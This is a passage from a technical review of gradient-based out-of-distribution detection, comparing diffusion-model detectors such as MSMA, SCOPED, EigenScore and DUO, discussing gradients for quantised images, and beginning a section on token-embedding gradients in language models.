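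Some of MSMA's other image results are near perfect, probably in large part because of how the images were resized. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, MSMA detected resized photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN with AUROCs of 0.999 or 1.000. TinyImageNet shows 200 kinds of object, so its photographs should be harder to detect than house numbers if MSMA were recognising unfamiliar subjects, but they were easier. In a later comparison by Barkley and colleagues, MSMA scored only 0.615 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs have the same format as CIFAR-10's.

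### Brain scans by age

In an experiment closer to practical use, Mahmood and colleagues trained on about 10,000 slices from magnetic resonance brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 and tested on scans of younger children. As the age of the younger children increased, their scans looked more like the training scans and became harder to detect as out-of-distribution. At a threshold that accepted 95% of scans from the 9-to-11 group, the Gaussian-mixture version accepted 0.2% of scans at age one and 30.5% at age six.

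A classifier trained to distinguish the older children from one-year-olds detected one-year-olds perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.648 for two-year-olds and 0.815 for six-year-olds. MSMA, trained without any examples of younger children, did much better on the ages that the classifier had not seen.

The scans of younger children came from a different research project, so differences in scanners or imaging settings may have made them easier to detect. Those differences alone would not explain why detection declined steadily with age, but they could account for part of the AUROC of 0.950 at age six. The experiment cannot show how much, because it included no scans of 9-to-11-year-olds from the younger children's project.

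### Dividing the squared norm by the curvature

SCOPED, Barkley and colleagues' detector, replaces the ten norms with the ratio of the squared gradient norm to the curvature, which have the same average over samples from the density. Their procedure for images is:

1. Add noise to the image at step 1 and step 300 of the diffusion model's noise schedule. Barkley and colleagues chose these steps by measuring how much of the CIFAR-10 images' signal survives, without looking at OOD data.
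2. At each step, run the network once to get the gradient, and estimate the curvature.
3. Compute the ratio, and find its density under a smooth curve fitted to the ratios of in-distribution images.
4. Use the larger of the two negative log-densities as the detection score.

Computing the exact curvature would require one derivative for every number in the image. SCOPED instead draws a random vector v, multiplies it by the matrix J of derivatives of the gradient, and computes −vᵀJv. The average of −vᵀJv is the curvature if the entries of v are independent with mean zero and variance one. Each product takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and Barkley and colleagues found that a single random vector is often enough.

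The table gives AUROCs for models with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and averages that also include tests with SVHN or CelebA faces in that role. Barkley and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper.

| Method | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Average of nine pairs | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.652 | 1,000 |
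| MSMA | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.928 | 10 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.918 | 10 |
| SCOPED, two steps | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 | 0.892 | 4 |
| SCOPED, step 300 only | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.460 | 0.884 | 2 |

SCOPED detects out-of-distribution inputs much better than the likelihood does. It needs four evaluations, compared with ten for MSMA and DiffPath and hundreds or thousands for some other methods. MSMA had a higher AUROC than SCOPED on six of the nine pairs and on average. Dividing by the curvature therefore reduced the number of evaluations but did not improve detection over a set of plain gradient norms.

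The results depend strongly on the chosen step. For CIFAR-10 against faces, SCOPED had an AUROC of 0.885 at step 1, 0.280 at step 200 and 0.867 at step 300. At step 200, the faces' ratios were usually more typical of CIFAR-10 than the ratios of CIFAR-10 photographs. When Barkley and colleagues picked the best single step for each pair of datasets after seeing the results, the average AUROC rose to 0.944.

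SCOPED also multiplies the ratio by +1 or −1, matching the sign of the sum of the gradient's entries. This factor adds information about whether denoising would make the image brighter or darker overall. Barkley and colleagues describe it as resolving an ambiguity of sign, but the ratio's sign is not ambiguous, because the squared norm is never negative and the curvature has a definite sign.

This factor changes individual results more than the average. With the default steps, it raises the average AUROC from 0.870 to 0.892. It lowers the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.863 to 0.468, and raises the AUROC for faces against CIFAR-10 from 0.602 to 0.924. The theory behind the ratio does not predict any of these differences.

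### Whose density supplies the gradient

Barkley and colleagues used one diffusion model, trained on CelebA faces, for every image test. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, the network therefore outputs the gradient for noised faces, and the argument that the squared norm and curvature should balance does not apply. SCOPED can still work because it learns the usual ratio between these two quantities from example CIFAR-10 photographs. The ratio is then a useful feature of the image, but it need not measure whether the image is typical of the model's density.

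The robot-control tests are closer to the theory, because Barkley and colleagues trained each diffusion model on the same data that they treated as in-distribution. Each input consisted of the robot's state, its action, the next state and the reward at one step of a simulation. For a model trained on data from a simulated humanoid standing, the ratios clustered near 1 on standing data and were higher and more spread out on walking data.

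SCOPED had an AUROC of 1.000 in all ten comparisons of this kind. Four of these were between control policies trained for the same task from different random seeds. The detector can therefore recognise very small changes in behaviour, but it would also flag a newly trained policy that does the same job as out-of-distribution.

On D4RL, another collection of robot-control data, SCOPED separated most datasets almost perfectly for a hopping and a two-legged robot, but did less well for a four-legged one. For the hopping and two-legged robots, models trained on everything a partly trained agent did while it was learning were consistently worse than models trained on data from a single policy. Barkley and colleagues suggest that such mixtures contain noisy and inconsistent behaviour, which makes them harder to separate from other data.

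DiffPath, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), also uses one diffusion model for many in-distribution datasets. It follows the path that the model's differential equation traces from an image to Gaussian noise. The input gradient determines the speed along this path, so DiffPath still uses gradient norms, but it adds the path's curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along it. One version uses only the curvature, and another combines gradient norms and curvature in six numbers.

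Both detectors scored lower in later tests. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report figures for the same nine pairs that average 0.80 for SCOPED and 0.81 for DiffPath, down from 0.89 and 0.92. With house numbers as in-distribution data and faces as OOD, DiffPath's AUROC was 0.328, compared with 0.979 in Barkley and colleagues' table. The two comparisons used different diffusion models and resized the images differently, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop.

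### From the gradient to its derivatives

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, argue against using the gradient norm at all. With a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, they summed the squared norm of the estimated noise over many noise levels. The sums for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlapped heavily, and images of house numbers had smaller sums than CIFAR-10 images, the reverse of the expected order. The rate at which the estimate changed between noise levels had the same two problems. A two-sided detector such as MSMA can cope with the reversal, but the overlap with CIFAR-100 is harder to overcome.

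Their detector, EigenScore, measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. For a noisy image x̃, the covariance matrix of the possible clean images is

Cov[x | x̃] = σ²(I + σ²∇²log p_σ(x̃)),

where ∇²log p_σ is the matrix of second derivatives. It describes how the gradient changes around the image and doesn't depend on the gradient's length. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances along its main directions, and their sum is σ²(d − σ²κ_σ), which contains the same curvature as SCOPED's ratio.

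The equal mixture of two Gaussians at −5 and 5 shows why this can work where the norm fails. It is the density of clean data that take only those two values, after Gaussian noise with σ = 1 is added. The gradient is zero at both the midpoint and the peaks, but the second derivative at the midpoint is 24, so the variance of the clean value there is 1 + 24 = 25. This is correct, because the noisy value is equally likely to have come from −5 or 5. At the peaks the second derivative is almost −1, so the variance is almost zero.

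Shoushtari and colleagues keep only the three largest eigenvalues at each noise level. They argue that the smaller ones mostly reflect the added noise at high noise levels. To find the largest, they repeatedly make small changes to the noisy image in a few directions and measure how the denoised image changes. They then standardise the results using in-distribution data and sum them over several noise levels.

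EigenScore's AUROC averaged 0.869 over 12 dataset pairs, compared with 0.817 for the best rival. However, Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels and the averaging method separately for each pair, using validation images that included some from the OOD dataset. With one fixed setting for all pairs, the average fell to 0.834. Most of the loss came from CIFAR-100 against faces, where the AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.448. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it fell only from 0.884 to 0.869, so tuning does not explain that result.

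### When unfamiliar images are easier to denoise

Shoushtari and colleagues also claim that the denoising error is guaranteed to be larger, on average, for OOD images. But their proof compares two denoisers on the same OOD images and shows that the one trained on other data does worse. A detector compares one denoiser's errors on two sets of images, which the proof does not cover.

Javid and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with EigenScore, prove what happens in that case. Write P for the in-distribution data and Q for the OOD data, with noised densities p_σ and q_σ. If the denoiser is the best possible one for P, the difference between its average squared errors on the two datasets is

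error on Q − error on P = V_Q − V_P + σ⁴E_Q‖∇log p_σ − ∇log q_σ‖².

V_P is the average error of the best denoiser for P on its own data, and V_Q is the same for Q. The last term is never negative, because using the wrong denoiser can only increase the error. But if the OOD images are easier to denoise than images from P, V_Q − V_P is negative and can outweigh the last term. The likelihood fails on simple images for a similar reason, except that the difference is in entropy rather than denoising error.

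For example, reconstruction error from a denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.148 against the house numbers in SVHN. Javid and colleagues trained a second denoiser on the house numbers to estimate each term. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the extra error from using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage. The reversal would therefore remain even with a perfect denoiser.

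Methods that measure reconstruction error can work on this pair, but published results conflict. DDPM-OOD, which compares images with their reconstructions from many noise levels, had an AUROC of 0.390 in Barkley and colleagues' table but 0.944 in the tables of Shoushtari and colleagues and Javid and colleagues.

Javid and colleagues' own detector, DUO, combines reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, it changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, records how the activations of a layer inside the denoiser respond, and sums the three largest eigenvalues of these responses. Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity inside the network because later layers can weaken the signal before it reaches the output.

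DUO sets its parameters without OOD data. It rotates and flips the in-distribution images and uses the layer where the sensitivity best distinguishes the altered copies from the originals. It then uses the noise levels at which the sensitivity varies least among the original images. The altered copies also determine the weight on reconstruction error, which is only 0.21 for CIFAR-10. This low weight protects the detector from the reversal on house numbers, where its AUROC is 0.986.

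DUO averaged 0.897 over the 12 pairs, and EigenScore averaged 0.838 over the same pairs. The sensitivity alone averaged 0.856 and reconstruction error alone 0.704. DUO needs 197 network evaluations and 0.28 seconds per image, whereas EigenScore needs 7,000 evaluations and 9.48 seconds. DiffPath needs only ten evaluations but takes about as long as DUO, because it has to run them one after another.

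### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Replacing the norm makes the largest difference for near-OOD pairs, in which the unfamiliar images closely resemble the training data. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each used in turn as the training set and the other as the OOD set. The MSMA figure comes from Barkley and colleagues and the others from Javid and colleagues.

| Method | Quantity measured | Trained or calibrated on CIFAR-10, OOD CIFAR-100 | Trained or calibrated on CIFAR-100, OOD CIFAR-10 |
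|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | Gradient norms at ten noise levels | 0.615 | not reported |
| DiffPath | Speed and bend of the diffusion path | 0.554 | 0.475 |
| SCOPED | Squared norm divided by curvature | 0.553 | 0.446 |
| Reconstruction error | Distance from the original image | 0.601 | 0.524 |
| EigenScore | Largest variances of the clean image | 0.880 | 0.642 |
| DUO | Reconstruction error and layer sensitivity | 0.876 | 0.657 |

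With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the detectors that use gradient norms do only slightly better than guessing, while EigenScore and DUO reach an AUROC of almost 0.88, about 0.26 higher than MSMA. That gap is approximate because neither Shoushtari and colleagues nor Javid and colleagues tested MSMA on their own diffusion models. The differences between EigenScore and DUO are too small to matter, since each test used 500 images from each dataset, which gives an AUROC near 0.88 a standard error of about 0.01.

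Results on TinyImageNet, the other near-OOD dataset in these papers, are misleading about the older methods. DiffPath had AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995 against it, higher than EigenScore or DUO, even though it could hardly distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. As with MSMA, resizing is a more likely explanation than image content. DiffPath's near-OOD average of 0.754 is above chance almost entirely because of TinyImageNet, so averaging over both datasets hides its weakness on the CIFAR pair.

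The gain is also much smaller when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 is the OOD data. DUO reaches only 0.657, and SCOPED and DiffPath fall below 0.5. CIFAR-100 covers ten times as many kinds of object, so a denoiser trained on it has probably learned to handle most of what CIFAR-10 contains. Its uncertainty then increases little on CIFAR-10 photographs.

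## Why quantised inputs have no natural gradient, and the substitutes

Image files store each colour value as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255. The input gradient describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but a whole number cannot change by less than one, so a stored image has no input gradient of its own. Energy-based models, flows and score networks return a gradient only because their training first places the whole numbers in a continuous space, and the gradient depends on how the training does this.

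### One pixel with four levels

Suppose a single pixel has four possible levels, 0 to 3, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability of a single value is called a mass, and these four masses are the whole distribution. It is undefined between levels, for example at 0.5, so it has no slope anywhere.

A neural network that computes log P(k) also accepts inputs such as 0.5 and returns a derivative at every level. But stored images contain only whole-number levels, so the data constrain the network's output only at those levels, and no amount of data can determine the derivative. For example, adding 0.1 sin(2πk) to the output leaves every probability mass unchanged but changes the derivative at each level by 0.63. Adding such a term for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would change the gradient by a vector of length 35.

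### Uniform and learned dequantisation

Researchers can't fit a continuous density directly to the stored values. As Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, the model could then reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test images, by placing an ever narrower spike on each level. A spike with a standard deviation of 0.001 steps, where a step is the distance between two levels, multiplies the density at its level by about 400. Such a model would also be useless for a gradient detector, because every stored value would lie at the top of a spike, where the slope is practically zero, and familiar and unfamiliar images would all have a norm near zero.

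The usual remedy is dequantisation, which adds noise to the stored values before training. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Uria and colleagues as an example. In uniform dequantisation, the noise u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel at level 1 becomes a number between 1 and 2. The noisy pixel's density is a staircase with steps of height 0.2, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) uses this staircase to compare models of discrete pixels with continuous ones, because the staircase's log-likelihood on noisy data equals the discrete model's log-likelihood on the original data.

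Uniform noise also stops the likelihood from growing without limit. If a model has density p, the mass it implies for a stored image x is

P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du,

where the integral covers all the noise that could have been added to x. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

E[log p(x + u)] ≤ log P(x).

Training on noisy images therefore maximises a lower bound on the discrete log-likelihood, which cannot exceed zero.

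The two sides are equal only if p is flat within each step. A model that fits this staircase perfectly has zero gradient inside the steps and no gradient at the edges. The norm would then be zero for every image where it exists, and the detector would do no better than chance.

Real networks are smooth, so they can only approximate the edges. Suppose a model's density rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over a distance w. Its log-density rises by log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, so its average slope is 1.10/w, which is 11 if w is 0.1 and 1.10 if w is 1. The width depends on the network and its training and can't be worked out from the masses.

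The gradient also depends on where the input lies within a step. If the noise runs from 0 to 1, a stored value of 1 lies on the edge between two steps, where the gradient depends most on w. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) centres the noise on the stored value, which puts that value in the middle of its step, where a sharp model has almost no gradient.

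Flat steps are also hard for a network to fit. *PixelCNN++* (2017) reports 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for a model of the pixel masses. With uniform noise, a continuous density and otherwise the same settings, the figure was 3.11, which is worse. Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Flow++*, call flat cubes an unnatural target for smooth networks and replace the uniform noise with noise from a second flow. This flow generates noise with a density r(u|x) that can differ from image to image, and it trains together with the main model. The bound becomes

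log P(x) ≥ E[log p(x + u) − log r(u|x)],

and the gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from r(u|x) to the way the model spreads its mass within the step. The noise can now take a shape that a smooth model finds easy to match. After 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, the flow with learned noise reached 3.165 bits per dimension, and a version with uniform noise reached 3.292.

Learned dequantisation improves the likelihood, but it doesn't make the gradient more informative about the data. As long as the noise stays within its step, the density of the noisy data is P(x) r(u|x). Inside a step P(x) is constant, so

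∇ log p(x + u) = ∇ᵤ log r(u|x).

In a perfectly fitted model, the slope inside a step depends only on the noise, not on the masses. It can still differ between familiar and unfamiliar images because r depends on x, but there is no reason for it to be smaller for the familiar ones.

### Noise wider than a pixel step

Gaussian noise extends beyond one step, so it can mix the masses of neighbouring levels. In the four-level example, the gradient of the noised density at 0 is 0.0003 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 steps. With a standard deviation of one step, the gradient is 0.69 and points towards the more probable level 1.

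The noise does not have to be very strong to hide the individual levels. For a long row of equally likely levels, the noised density ripples around its average by a fraction of about

2 exp(−2π²σ²),

where σ is the noise level in steps. The ripple is 1.4% at half a step and about five billionths at one step.

The main image experiments with the gradient norm used stronger noise than uniform dequantisation noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.29 pixel steps. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM on images scaled from −1 to 1, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03. One pixel step on this scale is 2/255, or 0.0078, so the noise is about 3.8 steps. MSMA's lowest noise level, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 2.6 steps.

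JEM and MSMA therefore avoid the staircase by measuring how the density changes over several levels. This smoothing also removes some real information. Suppose every training image has only even pixel values because it was converted from a 7-bit format. A model of the probability masses could detect an image with odd values, but after noise of 2.6 steps the two kinds of image would be practically indistinguishable. This is usually an advantage, since few users want to detect a change of file format.

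Mahmood and colleagues kept 0.01 as the lowest noise level because they considered it adequate for estimating the true gradient and because people cannot see such weak noise. Stored images, however, have no true gradient. As the noise shrinks well below one quantisation step, the gradient at a point x tends to (k − x)/σ², where k is the nearest quantisation level and σ is the noise level. It then measures only the distance to k and is zero for every stored value. Mahmood and colleagues never varied the lowest noise level, so their experiments don't show how the detector would perform with noise below one step.

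Researchers often measure the likelihood of diffusion models on dequantised images. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) does this with both uniform and learned noise. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* points out that uniform noise at evaluation doesn't match the Gaussian noise in training, and that this mismatch makes the measured likelihood worse. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes the same mismatch and calls dequantisation standard practice.

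The mismatch can also distort a gradient norm. Suppose the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 steps, so the gradient's entries have a typical size of 10 in training. Uniform noise moves each stored value by up to half a step in either direction. If neighbouring levels are equally likely, this raises the typical size of an entry to about 27, whatever the image shows. A detector should therefore use the same kind of noise as the network's training, or at least treat the reference images and the new image alike.

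### Stochastic quantisation

Another approach keeps the masses and makes a continuous input discrete by rounding it at random. Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, start from a rule for two levels. If x lies between k and k + 1, the rule rounds it up with probability t = x − k and down with probability 1 − t, so the average of the rounded value is exactly x.

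The log-mass of the rounded value is random, but its average is a continuous function of x:

L(x) = (1 − t) log P(k) + t log P(k + 1).

This is a straight line between the two levels, with slope

L′(x) = log P(k + 1) − log P(k).

In the example, the slope between levels 0 and 1 is log 0.6 − log 0.2 = 1.10. Unlike the network's derivative, this slope depends only on the probability masses, so it would not change if we added 0.1 sin(2πk) to the network's output, since that term is zero at every integer k.

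The slope jumps at each level, which is exactly where stored values lie:

| Level | Mass | Slope on the left | Slope on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | none | 1.10 | none |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.10 | −1.39 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −1.10 | −1.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −1.10 | none | none |

Averaging the two slopes at a level discards that level's own probability mass. At level 1, the average is (log P(2) − log P(0))/2, which would still be −0.14 if level 1 were a hundred times rarer relative to its neighbours. The ordinary gradient has the same weakness at peaks and valleys. The right slope minus the left slope, which is −2.48 at level 1, is the discrete counterpart of the second derivative and distinguishes a peak from a valley. A detector could also keep both slopes as separate entries. The lowest and highest levels have only one slope each, so fully black or white areas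 need separate treatment.

With many pixels, each value rounds independently, and L(x) is the average log-mass over the possible roundings. A stored image has no fractional parts, so rounding leaves it unchanged. The one-sided slopes are then the exact changes in log-mass when one colour value moves up or down by one level. Random rounding matters only when the input lies between levels, for instance after resizing or adding noise.

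In that case there can be 2³⁰⁷² possible roundings of a CIFAR-10 image, and a detector has to sample. For each sampled image X, it can multiply log P(X) by

(bᵢ − tᵢ) / (tᵢ(1 − tᵢ)),

where bᵢ is 1 if value i rounded up and 0 if it rounded down. The average of this product is the slope for value i. This is an example of the REINFORCE method, which Shah, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, describe as unbiased but highly variable.

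The variability is severe for images. At 3.464 bits per dimension, Glow's average for CIFAR-10, the log-mass of an image is about −7,400. If every value lies halfway between two levels, the multiplier is 2 or −2, so each sample gives an estimate of roughly 14,800 or −14,800 for a slope that is perhaps 1. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 200 million samples. Subtracting the average log-mass before multiplying reduces this to some 3,000 samples if all the slopes are about 1 and the values act independently.

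Even then, the norm would be too large. Errors in individual entries can be positive or negative, but their squares only add to the squared norm. If the true slopes and standard errors were all 1, the squared norm would be about twice its true value. The excess also varies between images, so it could change their ranking.

Farkya and colleagues also consider rounding to more distant levels. Extending the two-level rule in the obvious way, by giving every level some probability, makes the samples more variable and causes jumps in the rounding probabilities, so they allow only levels within a chosen distance and give nearer ones more weight. This smooths the result over a wider range, much as stronger Gaussian noise does.

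### Straight-through gradients

Ordinary rounding is deterministic, and its derivative is zero except at the halfway points, where it is undefined. A straight-through estimator rounds as usual in the forward calculation but treats rounding as the identity function when computing the derivative. Shah and colleagues credit the method to a 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues and call it the dominant way to train networks with discrete variables.

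If a network computes log P(round(x)), the straight-through gradient is the network's derivative at the rounded level. It needs only one backpropagation pass and no repeated sampling, but it again depends on how the network interpolates between levels. Adding the term 0.1 sin(2πk) to the network's output would change the gradient by 0.63 per colour value without changing any of the probability masses.

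The bias is small when the network's output curves only slightly between adjacent levels. If the log-mass is quadratic and the network interpolates it with the same quadratic, the straight-through gradient exactly equals the average of the left and right slopes. With only a few levels, the bias can be much larger.

In *IDF++*, van den Berg, Gritsenko and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in integer discrete flows, which are invertible models that map whole numbers to whole numbers and assign probability masses to images without dequantisation. The layers of these flows contain rounding operations, so training relies on straight-through gradients. In a small two-dimensional example, they compared these gradients with the change in the loss after small finite changes to the weights. With 8-bit data, the two always pointed in broadly similar directions, but with 1-bit data, the agreement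 fell to zero or became negative. Neither stochastic rounding nor replacing the identity in the straight-through gradient with a smooth approximation of rounding improved their results.

These gradients are taken with respect to the weights, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about input gradients. It also measures agreement by cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length. Training can succeed whenever the estimated gradient points roughly the right way, but a detector uses its length.

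The gradient's length can also depend on a tuning choice. Some straight-through estimators replace the identity with the derivative of a softmax function whose inputs are divided by a number called the temperature. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient's length varies roughly inversely with this temperature. They use separate temperatures for the forward and backward calculations, and for one network the best pair was 0.1 and 0.7. They chose these values by validation loss, which doesn't ensure that the gradient has the right length.

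### The concrete score

It is also possible to give up on derivatives and compare the probabilities of neighbouring inputs directly. Meng, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Concrete Score Matching*, choose a set of neighbours x₁, …, x_K for each input x and define the concrete score as the vector with entries

cᵢ(x) = (P(xᵢ) − P(x)) / P(x) = P(xᵢ)/P(x) − 1.

At level 0 of the example, the entry for level 1 is 0.6/0.2 − 1 = 2. "Score" again means a substitute for the gradient, not a detection score. If the inputs are continuous and each neighbour lies a distance δ away along one coordinate, c/δ approaches the ordinary input gradient as δ shrinks to zero.

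The concrete score is closely related to stochastic quantisation. The slope of 1.10 comes from averaging the log-masses of the two levels. Averaging the masses first and then taking the logarithm gives

log[(1 − t)P(k) + tP(k + 1)],

whose slope just to the right of level 0 is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.2 = 2, the concrete score. This is also the log-density after dequantisation with triangular noise, which reaches one full step to each side and is most likely to be near zero. Meng and colleagues use this connection to turn their discrete model into a continuous one and generate samples from it.

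The two substitutes rank inputs differently because the concrete score is not symmetric. A neighbour 1,000 times more probable than x contributes 999 to the concrete score, while one 1,000 times less probable contributes −0.999. The corresponding differences in log-mass are 6.9 and −6.9. At an isolated peak, where all K neighbours are much less probable than x, the norm of the concrete score is close to √K but can't exceed it. Differences in log-mass have no such limit, so they would better detect the isolated high-density inputs that approximate mass is meant to find.

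For a detector, the choice of neighbours matters at least as much as the formula. The table gives the norm of the concrete score in the four-level example for three choices of neighbours. In the one-bit version, two levels are neighbours if their binary codes (00, 01, 10 and 11) differ in one digit.

| Level | Mass | Adjacent levels | One-bit changes | All other levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.15 |
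| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3.07 | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 11.18 | 11.58 |

With adjacent levels, the rarest level has the same norm as level 0, which is four times as common. With one-bit changes, level 2 appears to be the most normal value, although level 1 is four times as common. If all levels are neighbours, the squared norm is

S/P(x)² − 2/P(x) + N,

where S is the sum of the squared masses and N is the number of levels. It then depends on x only through P(x), so the detector uses no more information than the likelihood.

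Meng and colleagues prove that the full concrete score determines the distribution whenever the neighbour relation connects all possible inputs. The ratio between any two inputs' masses is then the product of the ratios along a path between those inputs. This guarantee does not extend to the norm, as the tie between levels 0 and 3 shows.

Unlike densities, discrete masses keep their values under an invertible relabelling of the levels, and van den Berg and colleagues note that discrete flows therefore need no volume term. Encrypting a stored image, for example, leaves its likelihood unchanged. But the concrete score depends on which inputs count as neighbours, so the choice of format still matters. Brightness levels at least have a natural order, which categories and text tokens lack.

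The amount of computation also grows with the number of neighbours, because a model that outputs only P(x) needs a separate evaluation for each one. A CIFAR-10 image has up to 6,144 neighbours that differ by one level in one colour value, and 783,360 if that value can change to any other. Gibbs with Gradients, a sampling method that Meng and colleagues compare with theirs, estimates the ratios from the derivative of the mass function. This takes much less computation, but it again relies on the network's interpolation.

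A network can instead learn to output the concrete score directly. Meng and colleagues minimise the average squared difference between the network's output c_θ and the true concrete score. The true score is unknown, but expanding the square cancels the P(x) in its denominator. Apart from a constant, this leaves

Σₓ Σᵢ [P(x)(c_θ,ᵢ(x)² + 2c_θ,ᵢ(x)) − 2P(xᵢ)c_θ,ᵢ(x)].

Both parts are averages over data, so training examples are enough to estimate them. Instead of summing over all the neighbours, each training step samples one and multiplies its contribution by the number of neighbours. Meng and colleagues warn that this can make training noisy in high dimensions for some choices of neighbours.

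*Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models that corrupt data by changing one discrete value into another. Its network learns the ratios P_t(y)/P_t(x) at each noise level t, using a loss designed for positive quantities. Subtracting 1 from each ratio gives the concrete score of the noised data. A detector could therefore collect the norms of these scores at several noise levels, as MSMA does, without treating the input as continuous.

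### Which substitutes researchers have tested as detectors

Most of the evidence concerns continuous noise. JEM and MSMA use Gaussian noise several pixel steps wide. Normalising flows such as Glow require some form of dequantisation, so their results don't separate the effect of the model from that of the noise. For categorical data, *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (2023) tests a relaxation, which replaces each category with a point in a continuous space.

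Farkya and colleagues use stochastic quantisation to defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to cause errors. They round both the input and the network's internal features to 16 levels and combine the predictions from several random roundings. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 7.8%, while theirs fell to 53.1%. On unaltered images, their classifier was 85.9% accurate, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary one.

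They also detect attacks by measuring the mutual information between the rounded input and the rounded features (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and comparing it with the average for unaltered images. This test for unusual inputs uses a classifier and involves neither a learned density nor its slope, so it gives no evidence about how well the slope of the expected log-mass would detect OOD inputs.

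Van den Berg and colleagues studied straight-through gradients for training image compression models. Meng and colleagues found that the concrete score gave a higher likelihood than ratio matching, an older method for discrete data, on five of eight tabular datasets. It also produced recognisable handwritten digits from black-and-white training images. Neither paper measures how well its substitute separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

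## Gradients with respect to token embeddings

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokeniser splits the text and gives each token a whole number. Pixel level 101 is slightly brighter than level 100, but tokens 100 and 101 may be unrelated, such as a comma and half of a surname. A derivative with respect to the token number would therefore be meaningless, as would randomly rounding 100.5 to 100 or 101. The concrete score still works if someone defines which tokens are neighbours.

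The usual alternative is to differentiate with respect to the token embeddings. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of real numbers from a learned table with one row per vocabulary entry. Every later operation is continuous, so backpropagation can compute how the log-probability of the text responds to small changes in these vectors. A text of T tokens has embeddings e₁, …, e_T and gradients g₁, …, g_T, where each gradient has the same dimension as its embedding. The norm of the whole embedding gradient is √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_T‖²).

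### A token as target and as context

An autoregressive language model computes

log P(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Each token xᵢ has two roles in this sum. In term i it is the target, which the model predicts from the tokens before it. In all later terms it is part of the context. The embedding eᵢ matters only for the context role, because the model predicts xᵢ before reading it. Therefore

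gᵢ = Σ_{t>i} ∂ log p(xₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)/∂eᵢ.

For the last token, this sum has no terms, so its gradient is always zero. A token's improbability affects only the gradients of earlier tokens, not its own gradient. The first token has no earlier tokens, so a text could begin with a one-in-a-million token without any direct effect on the norm.

In a continuous autoregressive density, changing a pixel value can change both its own conditional density and those of later pixels, and the input gradient includes both effects. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding includes only the effect on predictions for later tokens. It is not the slope of a density over embeddings, so Hyvärinen's identity, which links the squared gradient norm to the curvature, does not apply to it. It behaves more like a parameter gradient, because the embedding acts as an adjustable parameter of those predictions.

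### The two-token case

The simplest example is a text of two tokens. Suppose the model multiplies the first token's embedding e by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities p with a softmax. Let y be the vector with a 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 elsewhere. Then

log p(x₂ | x₁) = yᵀWe − log Σᵥ exp((We)ᵥ),

and differentiating with respect to e gives

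g₁ = Wᵀ(y − p).

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, whose rows in W are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the first token is A, with embedding (1.10, 0), the model predicts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If A follows, y − p is (0.1, −0.1) and the gradient is (0.2, 0), with norm 0.2. If B follows, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9) and the gradient is (−1.8, 0), with norm 1.8.

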